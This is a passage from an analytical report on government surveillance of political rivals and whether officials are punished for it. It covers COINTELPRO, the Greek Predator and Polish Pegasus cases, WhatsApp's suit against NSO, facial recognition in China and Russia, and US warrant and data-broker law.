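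Criminal punishment did much less to restrain the FBI. In 1972 and 1973, after Hoover had ended COINTELPRO, FBI agents secretly broke into the homes of relatives and friends of fugitives from the Weather Underground, a group that had bombed government buildings. Prosecutors first charged a supervisor in New York, then dropped that case and charged former acting director L. Patrick Gray and two other former top officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller. They later dropped the charges against Gray.

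Felt and Miller argued that the president could authorise such searches for national security, and Nixon testified for the defence. A jury convicted both men in November 1980. The judge fined Felt $5,000 and Miller $3,500. President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the following spring, saying they had believed they had authority from the highest levels of government. While he was approving the searches, Felt was also helping to expose Watergate as "Deep Throat", the *Post*'s secret source, a role he revealed in 2005.

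Victims of the FBI's COINTELPRO program had to rely on civil suits. In 1986 a judge awarded the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 for the FBI's burglaries, use of informers and disruption of the party. The government paid the award, and the responsible officials paid nothing.

Political investigations still occurred after the reforms. In the mid-1980s the FBI spent more than two years investigating a group that opposed US policy in El Salvador. The bureau later disciplined six employees over the case.

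### Greece

In 2022 the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the centre-left party PASOK, both said that someone had targeted their phones with the spyware Predator. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found it on Koukakis's phone. Androulakis was also a member of the European Parliament, and its technicians found a message on his phone with a link that would have installed Predator.

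Greece's intelligence service, known as EYP, had also been monitoring both men by conventional means. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis had put EYP under his own office soon after taking power in 2019. In August 2022 the head of EYP resigned, as did Grigoris Dimitriadis, Mitsotakis's nephew and top aide. According to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026), the government called the monitoring of a political opponent a mistake and said it had not known beforehand. The government has always denied using Predator.

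The government faced few further political consequences. It survived a confidence vote in early 2023, and the governing party won that year's general election comfortably. Voters were also weighing many other issues, so the result does not show that they approved of the spying. But it fits Graham and Svolik's finding that most people who learn of an abuse still vote for the side they prefer.

In 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the case against EYP and sent four private individuals to trial for misdemeanours. They were Tal Dilian, the Israeli founder of Predator's supplier Intellexa, along with Sara Hamou, Felix Bitzios and Giannis Lavranos. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted all four of illegally accessing personal data and intercepting communications. Dnews reported that the prosecutor counted at least 87 victims. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and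 eight months. Greek law allows only eight years of that to be enforced, and the court suspended the sentences until an appeal.

Newsit's *Υποκλοπές* (2026) reports that the defendants intercepted the communications of five of the 87, including Koukakis, and tried to infect the phones of the other 82.

In *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty*, Human Rights Watch welcomed the verdict as the first in Greece to hold spyware executives responsible for the use of their product, but noted that prosecutors had not pursued whoever ordered the spying. The trial court asked prosecutors to examine other possible accomplices, espionage, and whether anyone had continued to trade in spyware after Greece banned the trade in December 2022.

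Two months later the Supreme Court's prosecutor, Konstantinos Tzavellas, refused to reopen the case on any of the three grounds. According to Το Βήμα's *Ο Άρειος Πάγος δεν ανασύρει από το αρχείο τη δικογραφία* (2026), he said that investigators had already known about the other suspects, that nobody had proved the theft of a state secret, and that the evidence of later trading concerned data-analysis software, not spyware. He also repeated the earlier finding that no state service had been involved with Predator.

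The victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, says the prosecutor closed the file one working day after learning that six new complaints and confidential documents were on the way. The government replied that politicians must respect judicial decisions, according to Dnews' *Greece’s Wiretapping Controversy Deepens After Supreme Court Prosecutor Rejects Reopening*. The Greek cabinet chooses the Supreme Court's prosecutor, which gives the victims a reason to doubt the decision but does not prove that it was political.

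Dilian also disputes the official account. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling*, he called the verdict a conviction without evidence, refused to be a "scapegoat" and suggested there might be a cover-up. He has long maintained that such technology goes only to governments, which are responsible for using it legally. As a defendant, he has an obvious motive to blame the customer, but if no government was involved, private individuals targeted politicians, ministers and intelligence staff for a client nobody has identified.

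Prosecutors have not questioned Dilian as a witness about who bought Predator, though he is the person most likely to know. In August 2026 Tzavellas's successor, Evangelos Bakelas, turned down four more requests to reopen the case. According to Dnews' *Latest Predator Ruling Renews Questions About Greece's Judicial Independence*, Bakelas reasoned that Greek procedure did not allow prosecutors to examine Dilian as a witness because he could face criminal charges.

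The remaining legal routes are slow. The appeal is due to begin on 11 December 2026, and lawyers quoted in Dnews' *Predator Wiretapping Case* (2026) warn that some alleged offences could become too old to prosecute. Eight victims are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, with a hearing due in April 2027. Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports that Koukakis has also taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights for failing to investigate properly. That court can award compensation if it finds a violation, but it cannot convict an official.

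Dimitriadis sued journalists who had reported on the scandal. In July 2026, an Athens court rejected his second suit against one of them (Simits, 2026, *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide's second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist*). Even when a suit fails, the reporter has to spend time and money defending against it. Human Rights Watch also found that the threat of surveillance had created a climate of fear among Greek journalists.

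### Poland

Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017, when the conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power. It cost 33.4 million zloty, of which 25 million came from a justice ministry fund for crime victims. RMF24's *PiS chce odtajnienia stenogramu z posiedzenia ws. Pegasusa* gives an official count of 578 people targeted between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been genuine criminal suspects, but the targets also included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. Citizen Lab found traces of Pegasus on Brejza's phone and several others, and the findings became public in December 2021.

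Magdalena Sroka, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus, told parliament that some services had initially thought the software unsafe, and that the police concluded in 2017 that Polish law gave them no basis for using it. She said that Bogdan Święczkowski, then the national prosecutor, argued that it was legal, and that the police later used it too. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* reports her account. Sroka is a political opponent of the people she accuses, but if her account is accurate, a legal opinion from a senior official was enough to overcome the resistance.

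PiS lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took over. The inquiry began work in January 2024, and prosecutors opened an investigation that March. After hearing 77 witnesses, the inquiry reported in October 2026 that requests for court approval had not mentioned Pegasus. It called the courts' control over the software illusory, according to Interia's *Komisja śledcza prezentuje raport. "Państwo nigdy nie miało pełnej kontroli nad Pegasusem"*. It also said that NSO, the Israeli manufacturer, could cut off the Polish services' access, and that Poland lost its licence in 2022. If so, the supplier ended Poland's use of Pegasus after the abuses became public but before the election and the prosecutors' investigation.

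On 1 December 2026 prosecutors said they recognised 44 people as victims and had nine suspects. The suspects include former heads of the domestic security agency, military counterintelligence, the police and the CBA. Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, is awaiting trial for transferring the 25 million zloty. The prosecutors mentioned no convictions in their update.

Several of the charges do not concern spying on opponents. The case against Woś is about money. Rzeczpospolita's *Były szef policji miał wiedzieć o problemach z Pegasusem. Usłyszał zarzut* (2026) reports that the former police chief is accused of failing to check whether Pegasus kept classified information secure, which he denies. Other charges do concern surveillance. Prosecutors allege that three CBA officers spied on a lawyer without sufficient grounds, took data from the lawyer's phone without the required court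 consent and misled judges in a related case. All three deny it, according to Forsal's *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach* (2026).

Zbigniew Ziobro, the most prominent suspect, has left the country. He was both justice minister and prosecutor general under PiS, and prosecutors want to charge him with 26 offences, most of them connected with the justice fund. In January 2026 he announced that Hungary, whose prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was a political ally, had granted him asylum. Orbán then lost an election. Ziobro arrived in the United States in May, on the day Orbán's successor took office, as Associated Press' *Former Polish justice minister who faces prosecution at home says he's traveled* (2026) reports.

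In July, Poland asked the United States to extradite Ziobro. It had not succeeded by late November, according to Europa Press' *La Fiscalía de Polonia pide al Parlamento que levante la inmunidad*. Prosecutors then asked parliament to let them pursue and arrest him over Pegasus as well. They suspect he used a supposed review of surveillance to read classified material for private purposes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prokuratura chce aresztowania Ziobry w sprawie Pegasusa. Jest nowy wniosek*.

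Ziobro's flight supports part of the theory about leaders who fear prison. Exile gave him an alternative to trial, but his safety there depended on who governed the host country.

### The Polish defendants' case

According to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026), PiS says that the services used Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security, with court approval and only against legitimate suspects. Ziobro says he acted lawfully. In parliament, Woś mocked the inquiry for discovering that secret services use wiretaps and that courts approve them. This defence has some support, since *Rzeczpospolita* reported in 2024 that courts had knowingly allowed the services to monitor encrypted messaging apps, even if their requests did not name the software.

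The strength of judicial approval as a defence depends on what the judges knew. A judge who approves the interception of a suspect's messages has not necessarily approved copying years of stored emails. If officers invented the grounds for suspicion, as prosecutors allege in some cases, the judge's approval is weak evidence that the surveillance was justified. No court has yet tested those allegations.

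The defendants also say that the government is persecuting them. Tusk, who leads the government, says the surveillance caught his wife and daughter. His justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, also heads the prosecution service. Ziobro held the same two posts, so this arrangement protected PiS officials until 2023 and now lets their opponents direct the cases against them.

In a related case, a judge has taken the complaint seriously. Dariusz Lubowski saw signs of unlawful political influence on the investigation of Ziobro's former deputy, Marcin Romanowski, who is accused of misusing the justice fund, and in December 2025 he cancelled Romanowski's European arrest warrant. Prosecutors applied for a new warrant and asked that Lubowski be removed from further decisions in the case, according to 444's *Európai elfogatóparancs kiadását kérték a Magyarországon bujkáló volt igazságügyi miniszter, Zbigniew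 Ziobro* (2026). Romanowski's warrant did not concern Pegasus, but the same prosecution service is pursuing both matters.

The dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal makes it even harder to find a neutral judge. In September 2024 the tribunal ruled that the Pegasus inquiry was unconstitutional. *Nielegalna komisja ds. Pegasusa przedstawi "raport". Ale?* (2026), published by wPolityce, an outlet sympathetic to PiS, sets out one objection, that the inquiry let politicians review surveillance that courts had ordered. Tusk's supporters did not accept the ruling because the PiS government had filled the higher courts with friendly judges, and the inquiry continued.

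Święczkowski, by then the tribunal's president, kept his immunity in an October 2025 tribunal vote. A year later the tribunal's longest-serving judge suspended him and took over. In November 2026 a meeting of judges agreed to let prosecutors charge Święczkowski in four matters, including one about Pegasus, but refused to permit his arrest. He says the meeting was invalid and passed no resolutions, according to 24Kurier's *Zgromadzenie sędziów w TK podjęło decyzje ws. immunitetów B. Święczkowskiego* (2026). HotNews' *Imunitatea președintelui suspendat al Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia* reports that Poland's central bank froze the tribunal's accounts because it could not tell who was entitled to use them.

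This means that half the country may dismiss even a well-founded conviction as revenge, which would make it a weaker warning to the next government. But none of this shows that the accusations are false. The forensic findings about Brejza's phone date from when PiS was still in power, so Tusk's government cannot have invented them.

The secret services may not work very differently in future, because punishing one government's officials does not stop the next government from misusing the same powers. Wojciech Klicki of Panoptykon, a Polish privacy group, argues in naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* that the partisan fight has obscured the underlying problem and that the inquiry's report should lead to a change in the law.

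### WhatsApp's suit against NSO

Victims of spyware often cannot sue, because they do not know about it or cannot prove who was responsible. A company whose systems carried the attack may be better able to sue. In 2019 engineers at the messaging service WhatsApp found that NSO had used WhatsApp's calling feature to install Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp sued in a US federal court over harm to the company itself, arguing that NSO had broken into WhatsApp's servers and violated its terms of service.

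NSO claimed to share the legal immunity of its government clients. An appeals court rejected that claim in 2021, and in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages.

In October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The total is small for a company that charges governments millions for a licence. Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed. The company had argued that such an order could put it out of business, so the injunction may threaten it more than the damages do.

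The lawsuit alone did not deter NSO. Court filings show that after WhatsApp sued, NSO developed another way to install Pegasus through WhatsApp and used it until technical changes blocked it in 2020. Unlike the warrant check in Mali, the changes worked because WhatsApp controlled them and wanted to keep the spies out. NSO's government customers were not defendants, so the case did not penalize the officials who wanted the information.

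### Who pays, and when

In all these cases, the people with the most power avoided the heaviest legal penalties. Nixon received a pardon, while close aides went to prison. A Greek court convicted four people tied to the supplier, but prosecutors had already cleared state officials. Ziobro is abroad, while former subordinates face charges at home. Prosecuting subordinates can still deter abuse, but if AI does their work, there will be fewer of them to prosecute.

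The penalties also came late. About eight years passed between the FBI's break-ins and Felt's fine, and about the same between the purchase of Pegasus and the indictment of Woś. At the discount rate used earlier, 10 per cent a year, a penalty eight years away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one. Losing a job is a milder penalty but comes much faster. The two Greek officials resigned within days of Androulakis's complaint.

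Legal punishment depended heavily on whether investigators answered to the people under investigation. Nixon's opponents controlled Congress, so the Senate could investigate the president while he was still in office. Polish prosecutors charged the service chiefs only after the government changed. In Greece the same party has governed since before the spying began, and prosecutors have brought no state official to trial. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, and the evidence against the state may be weaker in Greece. But the pattern fits the theory that a ruler who controls prosecutors has little to fear from being discovered.

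A change of government can also cancel a punishment. Prosecutors won the case against Felt and Miller under President Jimmy Carter, and Reagan pardoned both men within months of taking office. Officials who expect their own side to return to power may therefore take the threat of prison less seriously.

Governments that use AI against rivals may be less likely to be exposed than these spyware cases suggest. In Greece and Poland, outside experts could examine a victim's phone and find traces of the spyware. A government that uses AI to analyse tax files, camera footage or messages it already holds leaves no traces on the victim's phone. The evidence would be in the government's own logs, and outsiders would need a court, an inspector or a leak to see them.

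### Abuses that never come to light

These episodes are known because someone exposed them, and there is no count of the operations that stayed secret, so they are a poor guide to how often exposure happens. With slightly different luck, some of them might have stayed secret too. The Media burglars happened to choose an office that held revealing files. A security guard discovered the Watergate break-in because he noticed tape on a door lock. Androulakis had access to a phone-checking service that was unavailable to most Greeks.

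Exposed cases probably differ systematically from hidden ones. In the earlier arithmetic, an operation with five participants had about a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 50 had about a 64 per cent chance. If a government ran 100 small operations and ten large ones, outsiders would discover about ten small ones and six large ones. The large operations would make up 9 per cent of the abuses but about 38 per cent of the known cases. A historian who studied only the known cases would overestimate how many people it takes to spy on a rival, and therefore how much those people's consciences protect the rival.

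The record also leaves out successful deterrence. If fear of punishment stops 90 of 100 tempted ministers, and journalists expose five of the remaining ten, historians can study five cases where deterrence failed but none of the 90 where it worked. Dean's list of Democrats is a rare record of an abuse that officials refused to carry out, and it became known only because the Watergate investigations uncovered so much else.

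Choosing famous cases also biases the selection towards those that ended in punishment. Journalists revealed in 2021 that someone had used Pegasus spyware against reporters in Hungary, and prosecutors there closed their investigation the next year without charging anyone. A history of accountability is more likely to include Watergate, though the Hungarian outcome may be more typical.

Complete records can reduce these biases. The Church Committee searched the agencies' files for abuses, including ones that nobody had reported. Poland's official count of 578 targets includes people who never suspected anything. Prosecutors have so far recognised 44 victims, about 8 per cent of the targets, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much of the surveillance was abusive, because the investigation is unfinished and the government's critics dispute its judgement. An independent inspector who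 reviewed a random sample of the 578 files could give a better estimate. The same method would work for an AI system if it logged every search and the inspector, rather than the agency, chose which ones to examine.

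## Deployed surveillance where courts and elections are weak

Police in China and Russia have used large digital surveillance systems for years, so their record is evidence of what officials do with the technology when courts and voters can do little to punish them. Independent inspectors cannot randomly sample police files in either country, and no opposition party is close to winning an election and opening them.

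### Arrests after digital surveillance in China

A government may leave its opponents alone because it does not know who they are. In Xu's theory (*To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2020), people who fear arrest hide their opinions, so an authoritarian government cannot tell the few who would organise a protest from the many who would only join one. It therefore spends money on welfare and public services to keep the many content, which leaves the organisers without followers. Once surveillance identifies the organisers, arresting them is cheaper. If Xu is right, the organisers had been protected only by the government's ignorance, and once it can identify them, no fear of punishment stops it from arresting them.

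Xu tests the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to internet monitoring tools and to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the police blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, and later work added facial recognition.

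Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare the change in conduct in counties that had it with the change over the same years in counties that did not. If political detentions rose from 0.10 to 0.25 per county in the first group and from 0.10 to 0.15 in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.10 detentions per county. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

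For the first phase, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Counties that had the system by 2005 later spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicts. The increase is 3.6 per cent in a second model, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same counties, leaving a gap of about 31 million yuan per county, slightly more than the extra 29 million spent on security.

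For the second phase, Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 in a US congressional commission's database. The 660 counties that the Chinese authorities chose to try out the cameras detained, on average, about 0.095 more political prisoners a year than the comparison predicts. The average for all counties was 0.13. The effect remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

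Across all the pilot counties, this amounts to about 63 extra detentions a year. The true number could be higher, because the database lists only people whose cases reached human rights groups. Past political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, so the police are less likely to have put cameras where they already planned arrests. But counties that received cameras may have received other help for their police at the same time.

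By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide. Neither explanation would mean that officials had begun to hold back, but Xu cannot test either one.

### Unrest and the purchase of facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied why Chinese police buy facial recognition and whether it reduces protest. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition companies. They compared each prefecture (the level of government above the county) with itself over time.

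Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase of about 18 unrest events in one quarter (one standard deviation) was followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7.

Rapid growth or some other factor might cause both protests and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious connection to police budgets. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, much closer to the simpler estimate.

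The effect of the purchases on unrest is harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again and found that conditions that usually favour unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is probably not due to those prefectures being richer or more technologically advanced.

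This is good evidence that the technology suppresses unrest, although the counts come from news reports. If surveillance also discouraged people from talking to journalists, unrest would appear to fall further than it did. The study does not identify whom the police watched or detained. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. This supports the many-hands argument's claim that AI reduces the number of people a government needs. The argument also assumes that some of those people would have refused orders, and the finding doesn't show whether any of the officers who weren't hired would have done so.

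### From camera to detention in Moscow

Moscow's metro has a facial recognition system called Sfera ("sphere"). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in different countries, reports that the city introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay fares. In 2023 Reuters published *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri's investigation of how police use the metro's cameras against critics.

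Officials first put someone on a watchlist, often because of an earlier protest. A camera photographs passengers at the ticket gates, and software compares each face with the pictures on file. If it finds a match, officers at the station receive an alert and reach the passenger within seconds or minutes. In one case before a Moscow court, the alert arrived at 19:44 and police detained the man on the platform at 19:46.

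In May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in a Moscow square with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. Just over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest. They released him after a few hours but detained him again the same day. An official from the police's anti-extremism centre then advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child. After further detentions, and after a hooded man sprayed paint in his face, Chernyshov left Russia.

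OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, counted at least 141 preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that most fell on three days, with 37 on Victory Day, 43 on Russia Day and 41 on National Flag Day. Lena Masri of Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and none was charged. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that police had warned them.

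Everything in these accounts could have been done with a list of known critics and a calendar of public holidays, without software that predicts behaviour. Sania and colleagues report something similar about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in China's Xinjiang region that combines data on the Uyghur minority from cameras, medical files, utility bills and phones. The cameras use advanced AI, but the police detain people based on simple rules.

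Police officers still have to make the arrests that Sfera prompts, but they may not know the reason for them. IPI, a press freedom organisation, reports that Sfera flagged a journalist named Ivanov, who had no criminal record or unpaid fines, and that police held him for several hours without knowing why. His news outlet found that the system's photo of him came from the outlet's own post about his release from an earlier detention, when he had been covering an anti-war demonstration. Officers who know only that the system has flagged someone have little basis for refusing to make the arrest and little information to give a reporter.

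Russian courts have offered almost no protection. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reviews more than 2,000 Moscow cases, mostly against people who had joined demonstrations in 2021. Of 153 people who appealed against a guilty verdict, about 90 per cent lost. OVD-Info found that courts of first instance had rejected every known challenge to a detention that followed a facial recognition match.

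Russian law gives judges few grounds to restrain police use of facial recognition. Sania and colleagues note that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services. Moscow's IT department argues that its camera footage is not personal data, because the city stores it anonymously and the police identify the faces. Moscow courts have agreed, according to *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights*.

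People who challenge the state in court may become targets of surveillance for doing so. In October 2025, a rights group said that Moscow police were using facial recognition to detain men who had appealed against their conscription. Police took one of them, a 19-year-old, from the metro to a conscription centre, where about 20 others were reportedly in the same position, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025).

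OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that arrests at Russian protests fell by two-thirds in 2025. This is poor evidence of restraint, because people who expect a camera to identify them may stay at home. The report also found that the average sentence in political cases had grown from six years in 2021 to eight.

### Glukhin v. Russia

One Moscow metro passenger, Nikolay Glukhin, won his case in a court outside Russia. In 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed activist, and a banner about Kotov's case. Anti-extremism police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram and identified him. Days later, officers arrested him in the metro. A Russian court convicted him of holding a demonstration without giving notice, an administrative offence rather than a crime.

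In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the European Convention on Human Rights in two ways. Convicting Glukhin over his peaceful solo protest violated his freedom of expression, because the authorities had shown too little tolerance for it. Using highly intrusive facial recognition to pursue such a minor offence violated his right to private life.

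The Russian case file did not record that the police had used facial recognition. The judges inferred it from how, and how quickly, the police had found the man, and from reports of similar cases. If courts could not draw such inferences, any government could defeat most complaints about AI by leaving the software out of its records.

The judgment did little for people in Moscow. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be bound by the convention that September. The court could still rule on events before that date, but Russia refuses to carry out its rulings. The court has no police to enforce them and depends on governments that want to remain members. The ruling can still influence courts elsewhere in Europe.

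### Red health codes in Henan

Officials who have nothing to fear from judges or voters may still fear their superiors. In 2022 several rural banks in China's Henan province froze their customers' deposits, and many customers planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. People in China then carried a Covid health code on their phones, which allowed them to travel if it was green and meant quarantine if it was red. The codes of depositors who had no infection turned red.

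After a national outcry, Zhengzhou's discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors and that two officials had made the decision without authority. The commission removed one of the two from office, demoted the other and gave three more officials lesser penalties. This took weeks, far less time than any court needed in Greece or Poland.

Beijing has not explained its role. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a general pattern in which the central government tells local officials to keep order, then steps in when their methods provoke a backlash. Beijing also had a practical reason to object in this case, because its Covid policy depended on people believing that a red code meant a risk of infection.

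The discipline commission punished the misuse of the health codes, but the officials responsible for public order could still use other means to stop the depositors from protesting. When the depositors gathered in Zhengzhou again that July, men in plain clothes beat them. The authorities then began to repay the smaller deposits.

Superiors can also encourage repression. Xu notes that a county leader's promotion depends partly on local stability, so a leader who prevents a protest by arresting the organisers may gain from it. The Henan case is good evidence that superiors sometimes punish officials whose use of surveillance embarrasses them. But it is one case, and it became public because more than a thousand people could see the same wrong colour on their phones.

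### Critics who have moved abroad

Leaving the country does not always end the surveillance. Harrison and Wisniak draw on both documented and hypothetical cases to examine how governments use AI against exiles. Some of their evidence is fairly direct, such as a 2025 statement by the Campaign for Uyghurs, a US organisation, that the Chinese government had spread a deepfake (a realistic AI-forged video) to discredit the group's director, Rushan Abbas.

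The role of AI is less certain in other cases. A Chinese marketing company ran at least 72 fake news sites in 11 languages, and some of their material attacked Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the repression of Uyghurs. Harrison and Wisniak think the campaign likely used AI, but they infer this from other Chinese operations. Egypt has used an AI system to scan social media for 26 topics, including calls for illegal demonstrations, and the scanning may cover Egyptians abroad. Police cameras with facial recognition have covered Rwanda's capital since 2019. Rwandan exiles report digital threats, but the study does not link any particular threat to the cameras. The Chinese police campaigns that OpenAI uncovered are better documented, but only because an operator used a foreign chatbot.

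Governments also threaten exiles' relatives at home, and can use the same cameras and databases to do this as they use on everyone else. The exile's new country cannot protect those relatives. It can arrest an agent who follows a dissident through its streets, but not someone who runs fake accounts from another continent.

Some governments share surveillance systems. Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians fled to avoid the draft, reportedly joined Russia's facial recognition system in 2023, so people wanted by Russia could be found there too.

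### Backlash, mistakes and foreign suppliers

Public anger can force an authoritarian government to change a policy. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Beijing lifted most of the restrictions on 7 December, although economic strain also played a part. But the police later detained some of the protesters. Each arrest harmed one person rather than almost everyone, as the lockdowns had, and Fearon's model predicts that rulers can act safely in such cases.

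Anger may also lead to more surveillance, as the purchases that followed unrest in China show. In Iran the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. The cameras also failed to prevent the huge protests of January 2026. People had overcome their fear of the cameras, but this did not restrain the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

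The calibration dilemma predicts that people a government wrongly accuses will turn against it, which should restrain the government. This argument is harder to apply to Xinjiang, where, according to Sania and colleagues, the police platform flags people for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission, and its crude rules contributed to mass detention. A government that regards a whole minority as suspect may not count these as mistakes, and the minority has little power to punish it for them. In Moscow, too, police lost almost nothing by holding Ivanov for a few hours. The evidence that surveillance systems make errors is stronger than the evidence that errors lead governments to use them less.

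Foreign suppliers could in principle withhold the technology. Two of the companies behind Moscow's facial recognition, NtechLab and VisionLabs, have used chips from the US company Nvidia, which says it stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. Masri found customs records of at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products that reached Russia through third parties between April and October of that year. At least 57 listed graphics processors, which speed up face matching. The records do not show whether any of these chips went to the metro, which may not have needed new ones.

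Sanctions on software companies have had similar problems. The European Union and Britain sanctioned the Belarusian company Synesis in 2020 over the use of its video software against democracy activists, which the company called absurd. Moscow contracts from 2022 still listed the software, along with products from three Russian companies, so the city could lose one supplier and keep its system. NtechLab says that the metro no longer uses its technology, but the detentions continued.

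China depends even less on any single company. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one police contract. A company that won a contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A Chinese firm that refused such work on principle would give up a large commercial advantage, and the police could hire one of many others.

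## Laws and lawsuits on AI monitoring of critics

Judges in the United States and the European Union are freer than Russian judges to rule against their governments. But they can stop officials from monitoring a critic only if a law forbids the monitoring and someone has the right to sue. AI makes the gaps in those laws more serious because it can extract far more information from records that officials can already legally obtain.

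### Warrants and records for sale

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police normally need a warrant to read a politician's emails, and a judge grants one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime. They don't need a warrant to read a politician's public posts, even when they use software to analyze millions of them.

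For decades, courts gave little protection to records that people had handed to a bank or a phone company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over seven days of location records. The Court extended this reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), because even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

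Agencies can avoid the warrant requirement by buying location, browsing or other personal records from data brokers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by a writer at the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, explains that agencies read *Carpenter* as covering only records they force a company to produce. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that includes some people's browsing histories. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, which is part of the background to its dispute with Anthropic.

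Unlike an advertiser, a government that buys a broker's records can arrest or deport people. Defenders of the practice point out that nobody forces the broker to sell, and that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records.

Older software combined such records by matching a name or phone number that appeared in two databases. A large language model can sometimes identify a person from the content and style of what they wrote, and can infer political opinions from text that does not state them. Just Security suggests that an analyst could ask which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement or organise an anti-abortion rally. On the government's reading of the law, an agency that had bought the data would not need a warrant at any step.

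The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It had support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The intelligence agencies' own rules, also from 2024, call for extra protection of "sensitive" data, but each agency decides what is sensitive. The rules do not list even location records as sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's rules on AI in national security. The replacement includes a commitment to respect civil liberties but no explanation of how.

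Enforcement is also weak where a warrant is clearly required. If the police search without one, a judge can keep the results out of a criminal trial. That may help a defendant, but it doesn't help a politician whose browsing history an official leaks to a hostile newspaper, because there is no trial.

### How Section 702 reaches Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require US communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be outside the country. The agencies had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The surveillance court that Congress created after the Church Committee's investigation approves the programme's general procedures once a year but does not review individual targets.

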